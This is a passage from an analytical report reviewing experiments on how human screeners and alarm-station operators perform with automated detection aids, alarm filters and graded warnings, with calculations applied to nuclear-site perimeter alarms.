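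A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around suspected bombs. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames, which matches the performance of equipment in service. It was not designed to detect the 32 guns and 32 knives, so the screeners had to find those themselves. For one group, all the wrong frames were on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, drawn around something harmless in a bag that held a gun or a knife. A third group saw half of each.

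Screeners who saw miscues had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than those whose wrong frames were all on harmless bags. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less consistent. Response times did not differ, so the groups with miscues were not simply rushing. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a screener who examines a frame and dismisses it may stop searching the rest of the bag.

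The size of the effect is uncertain. In the group that saw only miscues, half of the knife bags had a wrong frame. If the frames did harm only on those bags, the loss there was about 16 points. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife bags had a wrong frame, and the same reasoning gives a loss of about 32 points. Huegli and colleagues think the mixed group did badly because its frames failed less predictably, whereas screeners who saw only miscues could learn that a wrong frame meant another weapon in the bag. It is also possible that one group was better at finding knives, since each had only about 33 people and no screener worked under more than one condition.

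The screeners did much better with bombs that the detector missed. They found between 90% and 93% of all the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they caught every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the unmarked ones. They also agreed with correct frames far more often than with wrong ones. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence against complacency, but add that nobody could become complacent with an aid that gets only 48 of its 80 frames right. Operators at a nuclear site would have less reason to doubt an accurate filter.

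Huegli and colleagues recommend that the system automatically send every framed bag for a second search, or that screeners have clear instructions to do so, rather than deciding for themselves whether a frame is right. Screeners should still look at every image for guns, knives and bombs. A second search deals with miscues as long as somebody opens the bag, since a swab for traces of explosive would not find a knife.

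An alarm station could adopt a similar rule and send a patrol to every alarm that its filter passes. This would be practical at Waterford, where DMA passed less than one bird alarm a day, but not at Y-12, which had an estimated rate of roughly 860 alarms a day. The rule would protect against an operator who wrongly dismisses an alarm, and against a miscue such as a box around a deer while a person crawls past at the other end of the zone. It would not help if the filter suppressed the alarm that an intruder caused.

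### From marked images to suppressed alarms

In all of these experiments, people saw every image, including those that the software had passed over. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. People without boxes found 74% of the Ts. With 90% accurate boxes, they found nearly all the marked Ts (say 99%) and 52% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks a share m of the Ts, people find more of them with the boxes than without when

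0.99m + 0.52(1 − m) > 0.74

This holds once m is above about 0.47. If the software hid every image it had not marked, the second term would be zero, and m would have to be above 0.75. These figures are rough because the 0.52 comes from only four images per person and would probably change with m. Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to settle for reasonable accuracy and deploy models early, because even mediocre models help. That advice assumes people can still see what the model rejected.

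They also recommend setting such models to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because people can correct false alarms more easily. For a filter that labels alarms, this seems right as long as operators have time to check the extra ones. If the filter suppresses alarms, each shift toward more false alarms brings back some of the alarms that the site bought the filter to remove.

The experiments may also overestimate how well people would catch a real model's mistakes. Matzen and colleagues placed Ts and Ls so that the unmarked Ts were no harder to see than the marked ones, but a real model probably fails most often on pictures that are also hard for people, such as one of a person crawling in fog. They accepted this difference so that they could separate the effect of the software's mistakes from the difficulty of the images. On the other hand, the letters did not move, while a person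 walking through an alarm clip stands out against the still background much more than a T stands out among Ls.

Experts may be less affected by faulty outputs than novices. Gastelum and colleagues asked people to find cooling towers of a particular shape in photographs that also showed smokestacks and windmills, with marks that were right 80% of the time. Wrong marks made online novices less accurate than no marks did. A small number of nuclear fuel experts from Sandia did no worse with wrong marks than with none, but with so few experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, a Sandia study of a text-based task, warns that inaccurate suggestions could impair analysts' decisions.

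Sandia's researchers advise against applying numbers from one task to another. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* compared the letter search with a nuclear safeguards task and found that the benefit of the aid and the effect of each kind of mistake differed between them. It recommends testing an aid in the setting where people will use it. For an alarm station, that would mean testing with real clips, trained operators and staged intruders.

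The experiments differ most from an alarm station in how often a target appears. A T appeared in 60% of Sandia's images, and 24% of the screeners' bags contained a prohibited item. At real checkpoints the figure is about 2% to 4%, and most of those items are tests or artificial images. Intruders at a nuclear site are rarer still. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at checkpoint rates, because people search less well for things they seldom find.

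## Search experiments with very rare targets

People searching for a target miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005) with a simulation of airport screening. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, see-through grey photographs of other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool. Wolfe and others repeated the test in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage, and people missed 20% of the targets when half of the bags held one and 46% when one bag in fifty did.

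At a nuclear site, the share of alarms caused by intruders is far smaller than the share of trials that contain a target in these experiments. A filter that removes nuisance alarms raises the intruders' share, which gives sites a reason to use one besides saving time. Whether operators would then catch more intruders depends on why people miss rare targets.

### Why people miss rare targets

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the images held a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, the response criterion moved towards "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The invented operator in the first section showed the same shift in criterion after a year of harmless alarms.

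People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguished between how much evidence an observer needs before calling an item a target and how long he searches before giving up. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. An operator could therefore miss a crawling intruder who appears as a grey smudge, either by looking at the smudge and dismissing it or by closing the clip before looking at it.

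In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested whether people sometimes see the target only after pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures for a tool among photographs of toys, food, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer. The last two rows of the table apply the formulas from the first section to the group that could not correct its answers.

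| Share of pictures with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools missed, no corrections allowed | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Tools missed, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| False alarms, no corrections allowed | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Criterion c | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity stayed the same and the criterion rose, as in the pooled results, although these values rest on only about 17 false alarms in all. Part of the rise is sensible. An observer who wants to give as many correct answers as possible, and who knows that a share p of the pictures contain a target, should set his criterion at

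c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

With a d′ of 3.7, the criterion that maximizes correct answers is 0 when half of the pictures contain a tool and about 1.05 when 2% do. Fleck and Mitroff's observers shifted their criterion by 0.78, about three quarters as far. Maximizing correct answers is a bad rule for a guard because it treats a missed intruder as no worse than a needless call.

Allowing corrections removed most of the effect. Before correcting its answers, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, about as many as the first group. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses happened because people had fallen into a quick rhythm of answering "absent" and noticed the tool a moment too late. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target when they can correct themselves. An alarm console could easily let an operator reopen the alarm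 he has just closed, but this would help only if he had noticed the person.

In the pooled experiments, feedback after every image made the criterion shift larger. Caruso and colleagues think that constantly confirming "absent" answers strengthened people's expectation that targets were rare. Operators seldom hear whether they were right to close an alarm, so laboratory results may exaggerate how far their criterion would shift. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found the usual rise in misses. They had announced on the screen whether tools would be common or rare, and operators likewise know without feedback that intruders are rare.

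Most of the pooled studies used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, so the evidence is thin at the rates that matter most here. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues mainly suspect differences between the tasks. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

Most remedies for missing rare targets have had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven that Wolfe and others tried in 2007. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not raise detection, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was showing short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, which is similar to the artificial threats that airports insert. The bursts also increased false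 alarms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) reversed the usual shift in a mock breast-screening task by giving people exaggerated reports of their misses. A site using this method would have to mislead its guards.

### Trained screeners, game players and camera watchers

Training does not seem to stop people from missing rare targets. In 2013 Wolfe and others tested newly trained airport screeners, who looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-ray images. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were scarce again. They had trained on this kind of image, so unfamiliarity with the task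 cannot explain why they missed more when threats were scarce.

Some of the lowest target rates studied come from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players search simulated X-rays of luggage for contraband. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game had 78 kinds of illegal item, of which 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Detection rates closely followed the logarithm of frequency, falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency.

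Players also had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so some of the loss may come from unfamiliarity rather than low expectations. Both causes would have a similar effect in an alarm station. Operators who regularly see colleagues walk across the perimeter in tests may recognise a walker at once but miss a method of entry they have never seen on screen.

Alarm clips, unlike baggage images, are moving video. In a Carnegie Mellon University experiment, people watched simulated video from several surveillance cameras for two hours. The researchers told them exactly what to look for and showed them two, nine or 25 threats. Those shown two missed about 45% of the threats, and those shown 25 missed about 25%. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes such threats as infrequent but obvious.

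This resembles an operator's task when a filter suppresses an intruder's alarm and only the raw video remains. The earlier estimate that a lone operator scanning 30 zones has a one in four chance of seeing a slow walker assumed that he recognises everyone who appears. If he missed 45% of them, the chance would fall to about one in seven. Guards also meet threats far less often than twice in two hours.

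### Sandia's search for one T in a thousand images

Sandia's psychologists tried to reproduce a guard's experience of seeing many harmless alarms before a real one. In a 2018 study, Speed and colleagues gave student interns a letter search much like the one Matzen and colleagues later used, but without boxes. Each intern judged 1,000 images in about two and a half hours, with two short breaks and at most seven seconds per image. A T appeared in half of the images for one group, a tenth for the second, a hundredth for the third, and only one image for the fourth. The thousandth image contained a T for every group.

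| Images that contained a T | Interns who found the T in the last image |
|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 5 of 14 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0 of 14 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 4 of 14 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 13 |

The result for the lone T is weak evidence about rarity. The paper gives the size of the group that saw only one T as 13 in most places and 14 in one, and later slides by Speed and colleagues give the result as 1 of 14. More importantly, the task was hard for everyone. Even the interns who saw a T in every second image found only about half of the Ts overall, and only 5 of the 14 found the last one. A gap at least as large as that between 5 of 14 and 1 of 13 would arise by chance about one time in six.

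If rarity alone controlled the outcome, the group that saw a T in every tenth image should have done better than the two groups that saw Ts less often, but none of its 14 members found the last T. A gap that large from the top group would arise by chance only about one time in 25. Speed and colleagues could not explain the result and planned more work.

The results for the response criterion are more consistent. The interns raised few false alarms and leaned strongly towards answering "no target", even when half of the images contained one. The one person who found the lone T had raised no false alarms in the preceding 999 images, so their success did not come from a readiness to call anything doubtful a T.

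Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human Performance*, then applied the design to a simulated perimeter. Birds, other animals and weather set off the nuisance alarms, and attackers set off the rest. Participants had to decide whether each of 1,000 alarms was a nuisance or an attack. For each alarm, they could see five-second clips from before and after the event, a live view, and an overhead map showing the alarming sector and the camera's direction. The four groups saw attacks at the same rates as the letter groups had seen Ts, and the last alarm was always an attack.

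The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff. The slides report results from 12 people, an average of three per group. As attacks became rarer, participants leaned more towards "no threat", as expected, but three people per group is far too few to measure the size of the effect. The researchers also acknowledge that the videos were too easy. Operators may recognise a clearly visible person however rarely one appears, in which case rarity would mainly reduce detection of faint or partly hidden intruders.

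### Should operators clear every alarm?

In their 2018 paper, Speed and colleagues use the letter experiment to question the rule that an operator must assess every alarm. They argue that as nuisance and false alarms come to outnumber real ones, operators fall into the habit of answering "no threat", so the rule may reduce detections. They first say that the rule "may actually be harmful" and later that the harm is "clear". The data support only the more cautious claim, because everyone in the experiment judged all 1,000 images and there was no comparison with people who saw a filtered selection.

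Speed and colleagues mention, without attribution, the opposing view that assessing every alarm keeps people alert, especially when real targets are infrequent, and makes somebody answerable for each decision. Their slides from the same year lend some support to the claim about alertness. One shows the Yerkes-Dodson law, an old psychological rule that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. It places people who supervise automated systems at the sleepy end in normal times and at the anxious end when the automation breaks down. A guard who clears a few alarms an hour may be closer to the middle than one who clears none.

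After two hours of steadily clearing alarms, 12 of 13 Sandia interns missed the T, so the work did not keep them alert enough. But nobody tested interns who sat idle for two hours before seeing the same image, and they might have done as badly. The point about answerability holds only to the extent that the record reflects real checking, and nobody really checked the alarm that was silenced at Y-12.

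An experiment could settle much of this by having one group of operators clear 1,000 alarms over a shift while another sees only the dozen or so that a filter passed, spread over the same hours. Both groups would face the same intruder at the end. Speed and colleagues proposed something close to this, a more realistic study with experienced operators that would vary the ratio of false alarms to real ones. No results from experienced operators appear to be public.

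The two sides may also disagree more than they need to. Speed and colleagues hope more broadly that a better display could both satisfy the rule and reduce the bias. For instance, it might group the alarms from one gust of wind so that the operator could inspect and close them as a single event. He would then decide "harmless" fewer times while still seeing every alarm. An intruder who crossed during the gust would be in the group too, so the method would work only if the display made him stand out.

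### What a filter does to prevalence

Suppose that one alarm in 1,000 comes from an intruder, and that a filter passes 95% of the alarms that intruders cause and 1% of the nuisance alarms. Out of 1,000 alarms, the operator would see about ten nuisance alarms and, 95% of the time, the intruder's. The share of real threats on his screen would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. In general, if intruders cause a share p of the alarms, the filter passes a share s of those and a share f of the others, the new prevalence is

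p′ = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

which amounts to multiplying the odds of a real threat by s ÷ f, here 95.

Experiments give different estimates of how much such a change should help. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, going from 0.1% to 8.7% would recover less than half a standard deviation, about a quarter of the average shift. In the game Airport Scanner, detection followed the logarithm of target frequency, which implies a much larger gain because the frequency would rise nearly a hundredfold. Caruso and colleagues had little data below 1%, so the game may give the better estimate there, even though its players were casual. Sandia's data don't settle the question, because the filter would move an operator from conditions in which one intern in 13 found the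 last T to conditions close to those in which none did.

At a real site, intruders cause far fewer than one alarm in 1,000. With 860 alarms a day, the estimate for Y-12, and one intruder alarm in a century, the share is about 1 in 31 million. The same filter raises it to about 1 in 330,000. The table, calculated with the criterion formula above, shows how an operator with a d′ of 3.7 would do if he tried to be right as often as possible.

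| Situation | Share of alarms on screen that are real | Intruder alarms caught by filter and operator together |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000, no filter | 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| One in 1,000, with filter | 1 in 12 | 84% |
| One in a century, no filter | 1 in 31 million | 0.2% |
| One in a century, with filter | 1 in 330,000 | 5% |

No sensible operator would follow this rule. Under the same theory, an operator who counted a miss as a million times worse than a needless call would catch 82% at the second site without the filter and 94% with it. So the filter can help even there, if the operator responds to the true odds and stakes.

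The operator has no way to learn those odds from experience. Over a 30-year career of 220 eight-hour shifts a year, he would clear about 1.9 million alarms without the filter and 19,000 with it. In either case, there is only about a 6% chance that an intruder comes during one of his shifts, so he would almost certainly see only harmless alarms, even though the odds differ a hundredfold.

A supervisor could tell an operator that the filter has made each alarm more likely to be real. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations from instructions and expectations from experience affect search differently, so the message may not influence him as encountering real intruders would. Fleck and Mitroff warned their observers to resist answering "absent" automatically, but misses still rose as the target tools became rare.

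The filter can also make each remaining decision harder. The nuisance alarms that pass it are likely to be those that most resemble an intruder, such as a deer walking steadily towards the inner fence, while it removes the obvious ones caused by rain and blowing leaves. If this lowered the operator's d′ from 3.7 to 2, the filter and operator at the first site would together catch about 41% of intruders, fewer than the 49% the operator would catch alone. Using radar for the filter and video for the operator would avoid some of this, because a deer that looks like a person on radar still looks like a deer on camera.

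The more dependable benefit of filtering is that operators have more time for each alarm. Fleck and Mitroff's observers averaged less than three seconds per picture, and many of their misses came from answering too quickly. They point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and that a 2003 study by Gur and others found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately such readers detected disease. An operator with nine alarms a day could spend as long as a radiologist on each one if the site's timeline allowed it. Forcing people to answer more slowly failed in 2007, though, which suggests that having more time does not by itself make people use it. In their 2021 slides, Speed and colleagues add that operators who see alarms only for actual attacks may never see an alarm at all. A perfect filter would raise prevalence to 100%, but at a site with one intruder in a century,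 most operators would never assess an alarm.

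## Graded warnings or hidden alarms in baggage screening

A filter can leave doubtful alarms on the screen and show the operator how likely each one is to be real. The operator then benefits from the sorting and can still catch the filter's mistakes, if he looks at the alarms it marks as unlikely. Psychologists have compared graded warnings with two-state ones since the 1980s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. A 2026 baggage screening experiment added a third format, in which the software hides every image it has judged safe.

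### How a likelihood alarm works

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz described a graded warning, the likelihood alarm, which has several levels that show how probable a threat is. Like any alarm system, it computes a score for each event, but it uses two or more thresholds instead of one. In their experiment, people tracked a target while a simulated monitoring system helped them judge whether four numbers on a display indicated a problem. Graded warnings helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. However, Wiczorek and Manzey noted in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) that only four people took part and that the benefit appeared only when the tracking was hard.

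In Wiczorek and Manzey's own experiment, an alarm system in a simulated chemical plant checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. With one low threshold, it raised 68 alarms, of which 29 (43%) were real. A second, higher threshold split the 68 into 16 red alarms, 14 of them real, and 52 amber warnings, 15 of them real. The software was no better at detecting faults with two thresholds than with one, but the operator could see which alarms deserved the most attention.

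### Which alarms people open

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, had 30 students do simulated flying tasks while alarms warned of engine trouble. To respond, a student pressed a key, read the oil temperature and pressure, and then corrected the problem or dismissed the alarm. Each half-hour session had 100 alarms, 18 of them real. The graded version labelled 16 alarms "danger", of which 14 were real, and 84 "warning", of which 4 were real.

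| | Two-state alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms opened | 54% | 37% |
| False alarms opened | 54% | 27% |
| Real alarms opened | 56% | 80% |

With the graded alarm, the students opened fewer alarms but more of the real ones. If they opened all 16 marked "danger", they must have opened about 21 of the 84 marked "warning", or one in four. They probably did not examine most of the four real problems at that level.

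Under this scoring, the students had good reason to ignore the low-level warnings. They earned three points for opening a real alarm and fixing the problem, and nothing for opening a false one and dismissing it. They lost three points for ignoring a real alarm and earned one for ignoring a false one. Opening an alarm therefore raised their expected score only if the chance that it was real exceeded one in seven, and the low-level warnings were real one time in 21. Missing an intruder is far more serious than this scoring allows, so a guard should open alarms that are much less likely to be real.

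Wiczorek and Manzey gave 60 people two tasks, ordering chemicals and repairing faulty containers. Half of them had to decide on repairs from the alarm alone. With the two-state alarm, they repaired 70% of the containers it flagged. With the graded alarm, they repaired 99% of those with a red alarm and 31% of those with an amber warning. The cry-wolf effect remained but shifted to the warnings.

The other half could click to see a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. They checked 92% of the two-state alarms and 92% of the amber warnings, and made equally few mistakes with both systems. The graded alarm still left them more time for their other task. An alarm station operator with a working camera is closer to this second group, though video clips are seldom as conclusive as the pictures were.

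### Four levels treated as two

Later the same year, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether more levels would help more. They gave 44 students the same plant without the option to check. Green, meaning the container was fine, counts as a level in each version.

| Version | Alert | Number raised | Share real | Number answered |
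|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, but the number of missed faults did not change significantly. Since the students could not tell real alerts from false ones within a level, the table implies that they missed about 14 of the 30 faults with two levels, 12 or 13 with three, and 10 with four.

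With four levels, the students treated a yellow warning almost exactly like a green light. The yellow warnings covered about six of the 30 faults, and the students answered one warning in 34. As in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment, the scoring encouraged this, because it penalized a needless repair as much as a missed fault.

Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students had mentally reduced the four levels to two. Their laboratory in Berlin later tested a two-state alarm that sounded only for events the four-level version would have marked red or amber. By design, it stayed silent for about seven of the 30 faults, while a more sensitive two-state alarm stayed silent for one. But people using the less sensitive alarm responded every time it sounded, and they missed fewer faults overall than people using any other version.

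An alarm system that hides doubtful cases can outperform one that shows them if people would have ignored those cases anyway. This favours hiding them only where operators cannot check an alarm for themselves. With a video clip for each alarm, an operator can find a real threat among the doubtful cases instead of having to respond to all of them or none.

### Experiments that found no benefit

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), found no overall advantage for three warning levels over two. In their first experiment, 12 student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of aircraft on a collision course. They responded faster with the three-level warning than with the two-level one when the tracking was easy, and slower when it was hard, the reverse of what Sorkin and colleagues had found.

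The comparison was not quite even, because the graded warning distinguished threats from non-threats slightly less well than the two-state one (a d′ of 1.15 against 1.33, by Wickens and Colcombe's own estimate). Wiczorek and Manzey also question whether the graded warning was a likelihood alarm at all, because its levels reflected how close the other aircraft would come.

*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) used a more abstract task. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with advice that was right 93% of the time. The advice included an estimate of its strength, given as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, or words with or without a picture. The format made little difference. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, reports that people also did about equally well with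 two-state and graded advice.

In both works people used the aid, but far less efficiently than they could have. If a person and an aid make independent errors, and the person weighs the aid's evidence perfectly, their combined sensitivity is

d′<sub>together</sub> = √(d′<sub>person</sub>² + d′<sub>aid</sub>²)

A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 2.56 could together reach 3.25. Bartlett and McCarley found that people's performance best matched some of the least efficient models of how two judges might cooperate. Since people make such poor use of a simple "yes" or "no" from the aid, it is not surprising that graded advice adds little.

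### Three formats at a mock subway checkpoint

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked whether the best format depends on how accurate the software is. Graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing looked at X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a gun, a knife, scissors or a cutter. They had nine seconds for each image. A simulated aid gave its advice in one of three formats:

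- The two-state warning showed "Danger" or "Safe".
- The graded warning added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images on which the aid was less confident.
- The automated decision dimmed and hid every image that the aid judged safe, so the student checked only those marked "Danger".

Each student used each of the three formats for 100 images, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Zhou told the students how reliable the aid would be.

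With the two-state warning, the students' sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability. At 70%, 80% and 90% reliability, they did better than the aid would have done alone by about 70%, 41% and 11%, which puts their d′ at roughly 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. With the graded warning, sensitivity rose between 70% and 80% reliability and then fell. At 90% it averaged 1.87, below the 2.56 that the aid would have scored alone. The interaction between warning format and reliability was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

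Zhou recommends graded warnings for less reliable aids and a two-state warning or hidden images for highly reliable ones. The sensitivity results support only part of this, because the two formats differed significantly at 90% reliability but not at 70% or 80%. The case for graded warnings at low reliability therefore rests on the students' opinions.

Zhou also estimates that most participants would have scored a d′ of about 2 without any aid, but the experiment had no unaided condition. If the estimate is right, students using the two-state warning at 70% reliability or the graded warning at 90% did slightly worse than they would have done alone.

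### Why the graded warning failed at 90%

Zhou's explanation is that the intermediate messages add little when an aid is nearly always right, and that they cause stress and confusion. The table shows the messages the 90% reliable aid was set to give for every 100 bags.

| Message | Bags with a threat | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 |
| Warning | 3 | 4 |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 |
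| Safe | 1 | 56 |

Only 16 of the 100 bags received an intermediate message. A student who followed every "Danger" and "Safe" message and tossed a coin for the other 16 would find about 26.5 of the 30 threats and raise 8.5 false alarms (in the experimental sense), which gives a d′ of about 2.4. The actual average was only 1.87, so confusion over the intermediate messages cannot be the whole explanation. Students must also have overruled some of the confident messages, perhaps because the intermediate ones made them doubt the rest.

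Or one or two students may have struggled with the display. Each reliability level had only six students, and two scores of 0.6 and four of 2.5 would produce the same average.

The handling of the data adds to the uncertainty. Zhou recruited 21 students, reports excluding one because he was less accurate than the aid, and analysed 18, leaving two unaccounted for. Someone with a d′ of 1.87 could classify at most about 85% of these images correctly, so excluding everyone less accurate than a 90% reliable aid would probably have removed more than one student from the graded condition. The summary on the conference's website, also titled *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, reports different statistics, including a significant overall difference between the two formats (F = 10.88) that is not significant in the full paper (F = 0.93). Both versions report a significant interaction.

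### Trust in hidden images

After using each format, the students rated the aid on five aspects of trust, including how reliable it seemed and how much faith they had in it. At 70% reliability, they rated the graded warning highest on three of the five and had the least faith in the aid that hid images. Some said in interviews that they felt compelled to check every "safe" image carefully. They rated the two-state warning highest on all five aspects at 80% reliability, and the aid that hid images highest on all five at 90%.

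Only one of these 15 comparisons, perceived reliability at 90%, was statistically significant. If the formats made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of at least one significant result.

The students in the 90% group told Zhou that their confidence in the hiding format grew as it performed consistently, but they were in a poor position to judge its performance. Of the 34 images they saw for every 100 bags, seven were false alarms, so the visible advice was right only 79% of the time. They could not see the three threats among the hidden images, just as guards cannot see the alarms that DMA wrongly drops. Their trust more likely came from being told that the aid was 90% reliable and from having only a third as many images to check.

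### Where to draw the line

Zhou did not calculate a d′ for the hiding format, because students who see only some of the images face a different decision. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people catch more threats with hidden images than with either kind of warning. Zhou nevertheless writes that the automated decision did better than the human operator at 90% reliability. At that reliability, students using the hiding format could have caught at most 27 of the 30 threats, however carefully they checked. With the two-state warning, which produced a d′ of 2.8, a student with no bias towards either answer would have caught about 28, but would have had to look at every bag.

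A site could also hide only the images that the aid is confident are safe and show everything else. Zhou did not test this compromise, but its effect on 100 bags with 30 threats can be calculated from the settings for the simulated aids.

| Aid's reliability | Hide everything called safe | Hide only confident "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 bags left, 9 threats hidden | 77 bags left, 2 threats hidden |
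| 80% | 38 bags left, 6 threats hidden | 58 bags left, 2 threats hidden |
| 90% | 34 bags left, 3 threats hidden | 43 bags left, 1 threat hidden |

With the best aid, the screener looks at nine more bags and could find two more threats. Finding the remaining hidden threat would take much more searching, since it is among 57 bags.

Hiding only the alarms the aid is confident are safe adds more work at a nuclear site, where almost every alarm is harmless. The 90% reliable aid still shows the operator seven of the 70 harmless bags if it hides every bag it calls safe, and 14 if it hides only those it is confident about. At the same rates, an operator at Y-12, which has a roughly estimated 860 alarms a day, would have to check 86 or 172 of them. At 45 seconds each, that would take about one hour a day or two.

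The extra hour may be worth it. In the earlier comparison of two sites, the site with the good operator gained from a filter only if the filter passed at least 95% of the intruders that the sensors detected. A filter that hid every alarm it called safe would pass 90%, and one that hid only the alarms it confidently called safe would pass 97%. The same software would therefore make that site slightly worse or slightly better off, depending on its threshold. These percentages come from a simulated aid, and a real filter might be confidently wrong about more intruders than Zhou's settings assume.

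### Sandia's alarm station display

Sandia National Laboratories has patented a form of likelihood alarm for guards. *Central alarm station interface for situation awareness* (Speed, 2021) describes software that receives the place and time of each alarm, displays the alarms to the operator, and searches them for patterns. If it recognises a pattern, it classes the alarms as genuine. According to Sandia's summary of the patent, the software then assigns those alarms a threat confidence level, and a short-term projection helps the operator send responders to the right place.

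The inventor, Ann Speed, was lead author of the task analysis in which two experts wanted to see whether recent alarms formed a track towards a target. The display would do part of that check for them. The summary's rationale is that guards who constantly investigate false and nuisance alarms become less aware of the wider situation and worse at spotting real threats.

A hypothetical site shows why patterns of alarms carry so much information. The site has three rings of sensors, each divided into 30 sectors, and a storm sets off 40 alarms an hour at random. Three alarms moving inward through one sector within five minutes would then occur by chance about once in 110 hours of storm. But if each sensor detects 90% of intruders, all three would detect only 73% of them. If the software accepted any two of the three alarms in inward order, it would recognise 97% of intruders, but the storm would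 produce about three such pairs every two hours. A graded display could use both rules, giving three alarms in a row a high confidence level and two a low one.

Real storms would cause more coincidences than this, because one gust can shake neighbouring sensors in turn. An intruder who sets off a single sensor leaves no pattern, so his alarm would appear without a confidence level, among those caused by the rain. Sandia does not appear to have published a test of the display with operators, so it is unclear whether they would still look at such an alarm.

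### When ranking becomes suppression

An alarm that nobody opens is as useless as one the software deleted, and at a busy station a shortage of time is enough to leave alarms unopened. In the model by Bandlow and colleagues, an operator who needs 46 seconds per alarm can assess about 1,880 a day. If 2,720 arrive each day and the operator works down a ranked list, the lowest-ranked 840 or so go unopened. The site in effect suppresses the bottom 31% of alarms, with a cutoff that changes with the weather and the number of staff.

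Delay can have the same effect as hiding an alarm, even when the operator reaches every one. Without ranking, a lone operator at a station with 1,800 alarms a day takes about nine minutes to reach a new alarm. If the filter moves a tenth of the alarms to the front of the queue, the standard formula for priority queues predicts that those will wait about 25 seconds and the rest nearly ten minutes. An intruder who needs five minutes and is ranked low will finish before anyone looks. He would have finished without the ranking too, so the ranking does the site almost no harm and greatly improves its chances against intruders ranked high. At 960 alarms a day, low-ranked alarms wait about 26 seconds, only a second or two longer than they would without ranking.

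Time alone does not explain why the Berlin students answered one yellow warning in 34. They had learned that the level was usually wrong, and an operator at a nuclear site will learn this even more thoroughly. The share of intruders that a ranking filter effectively passes is therefore

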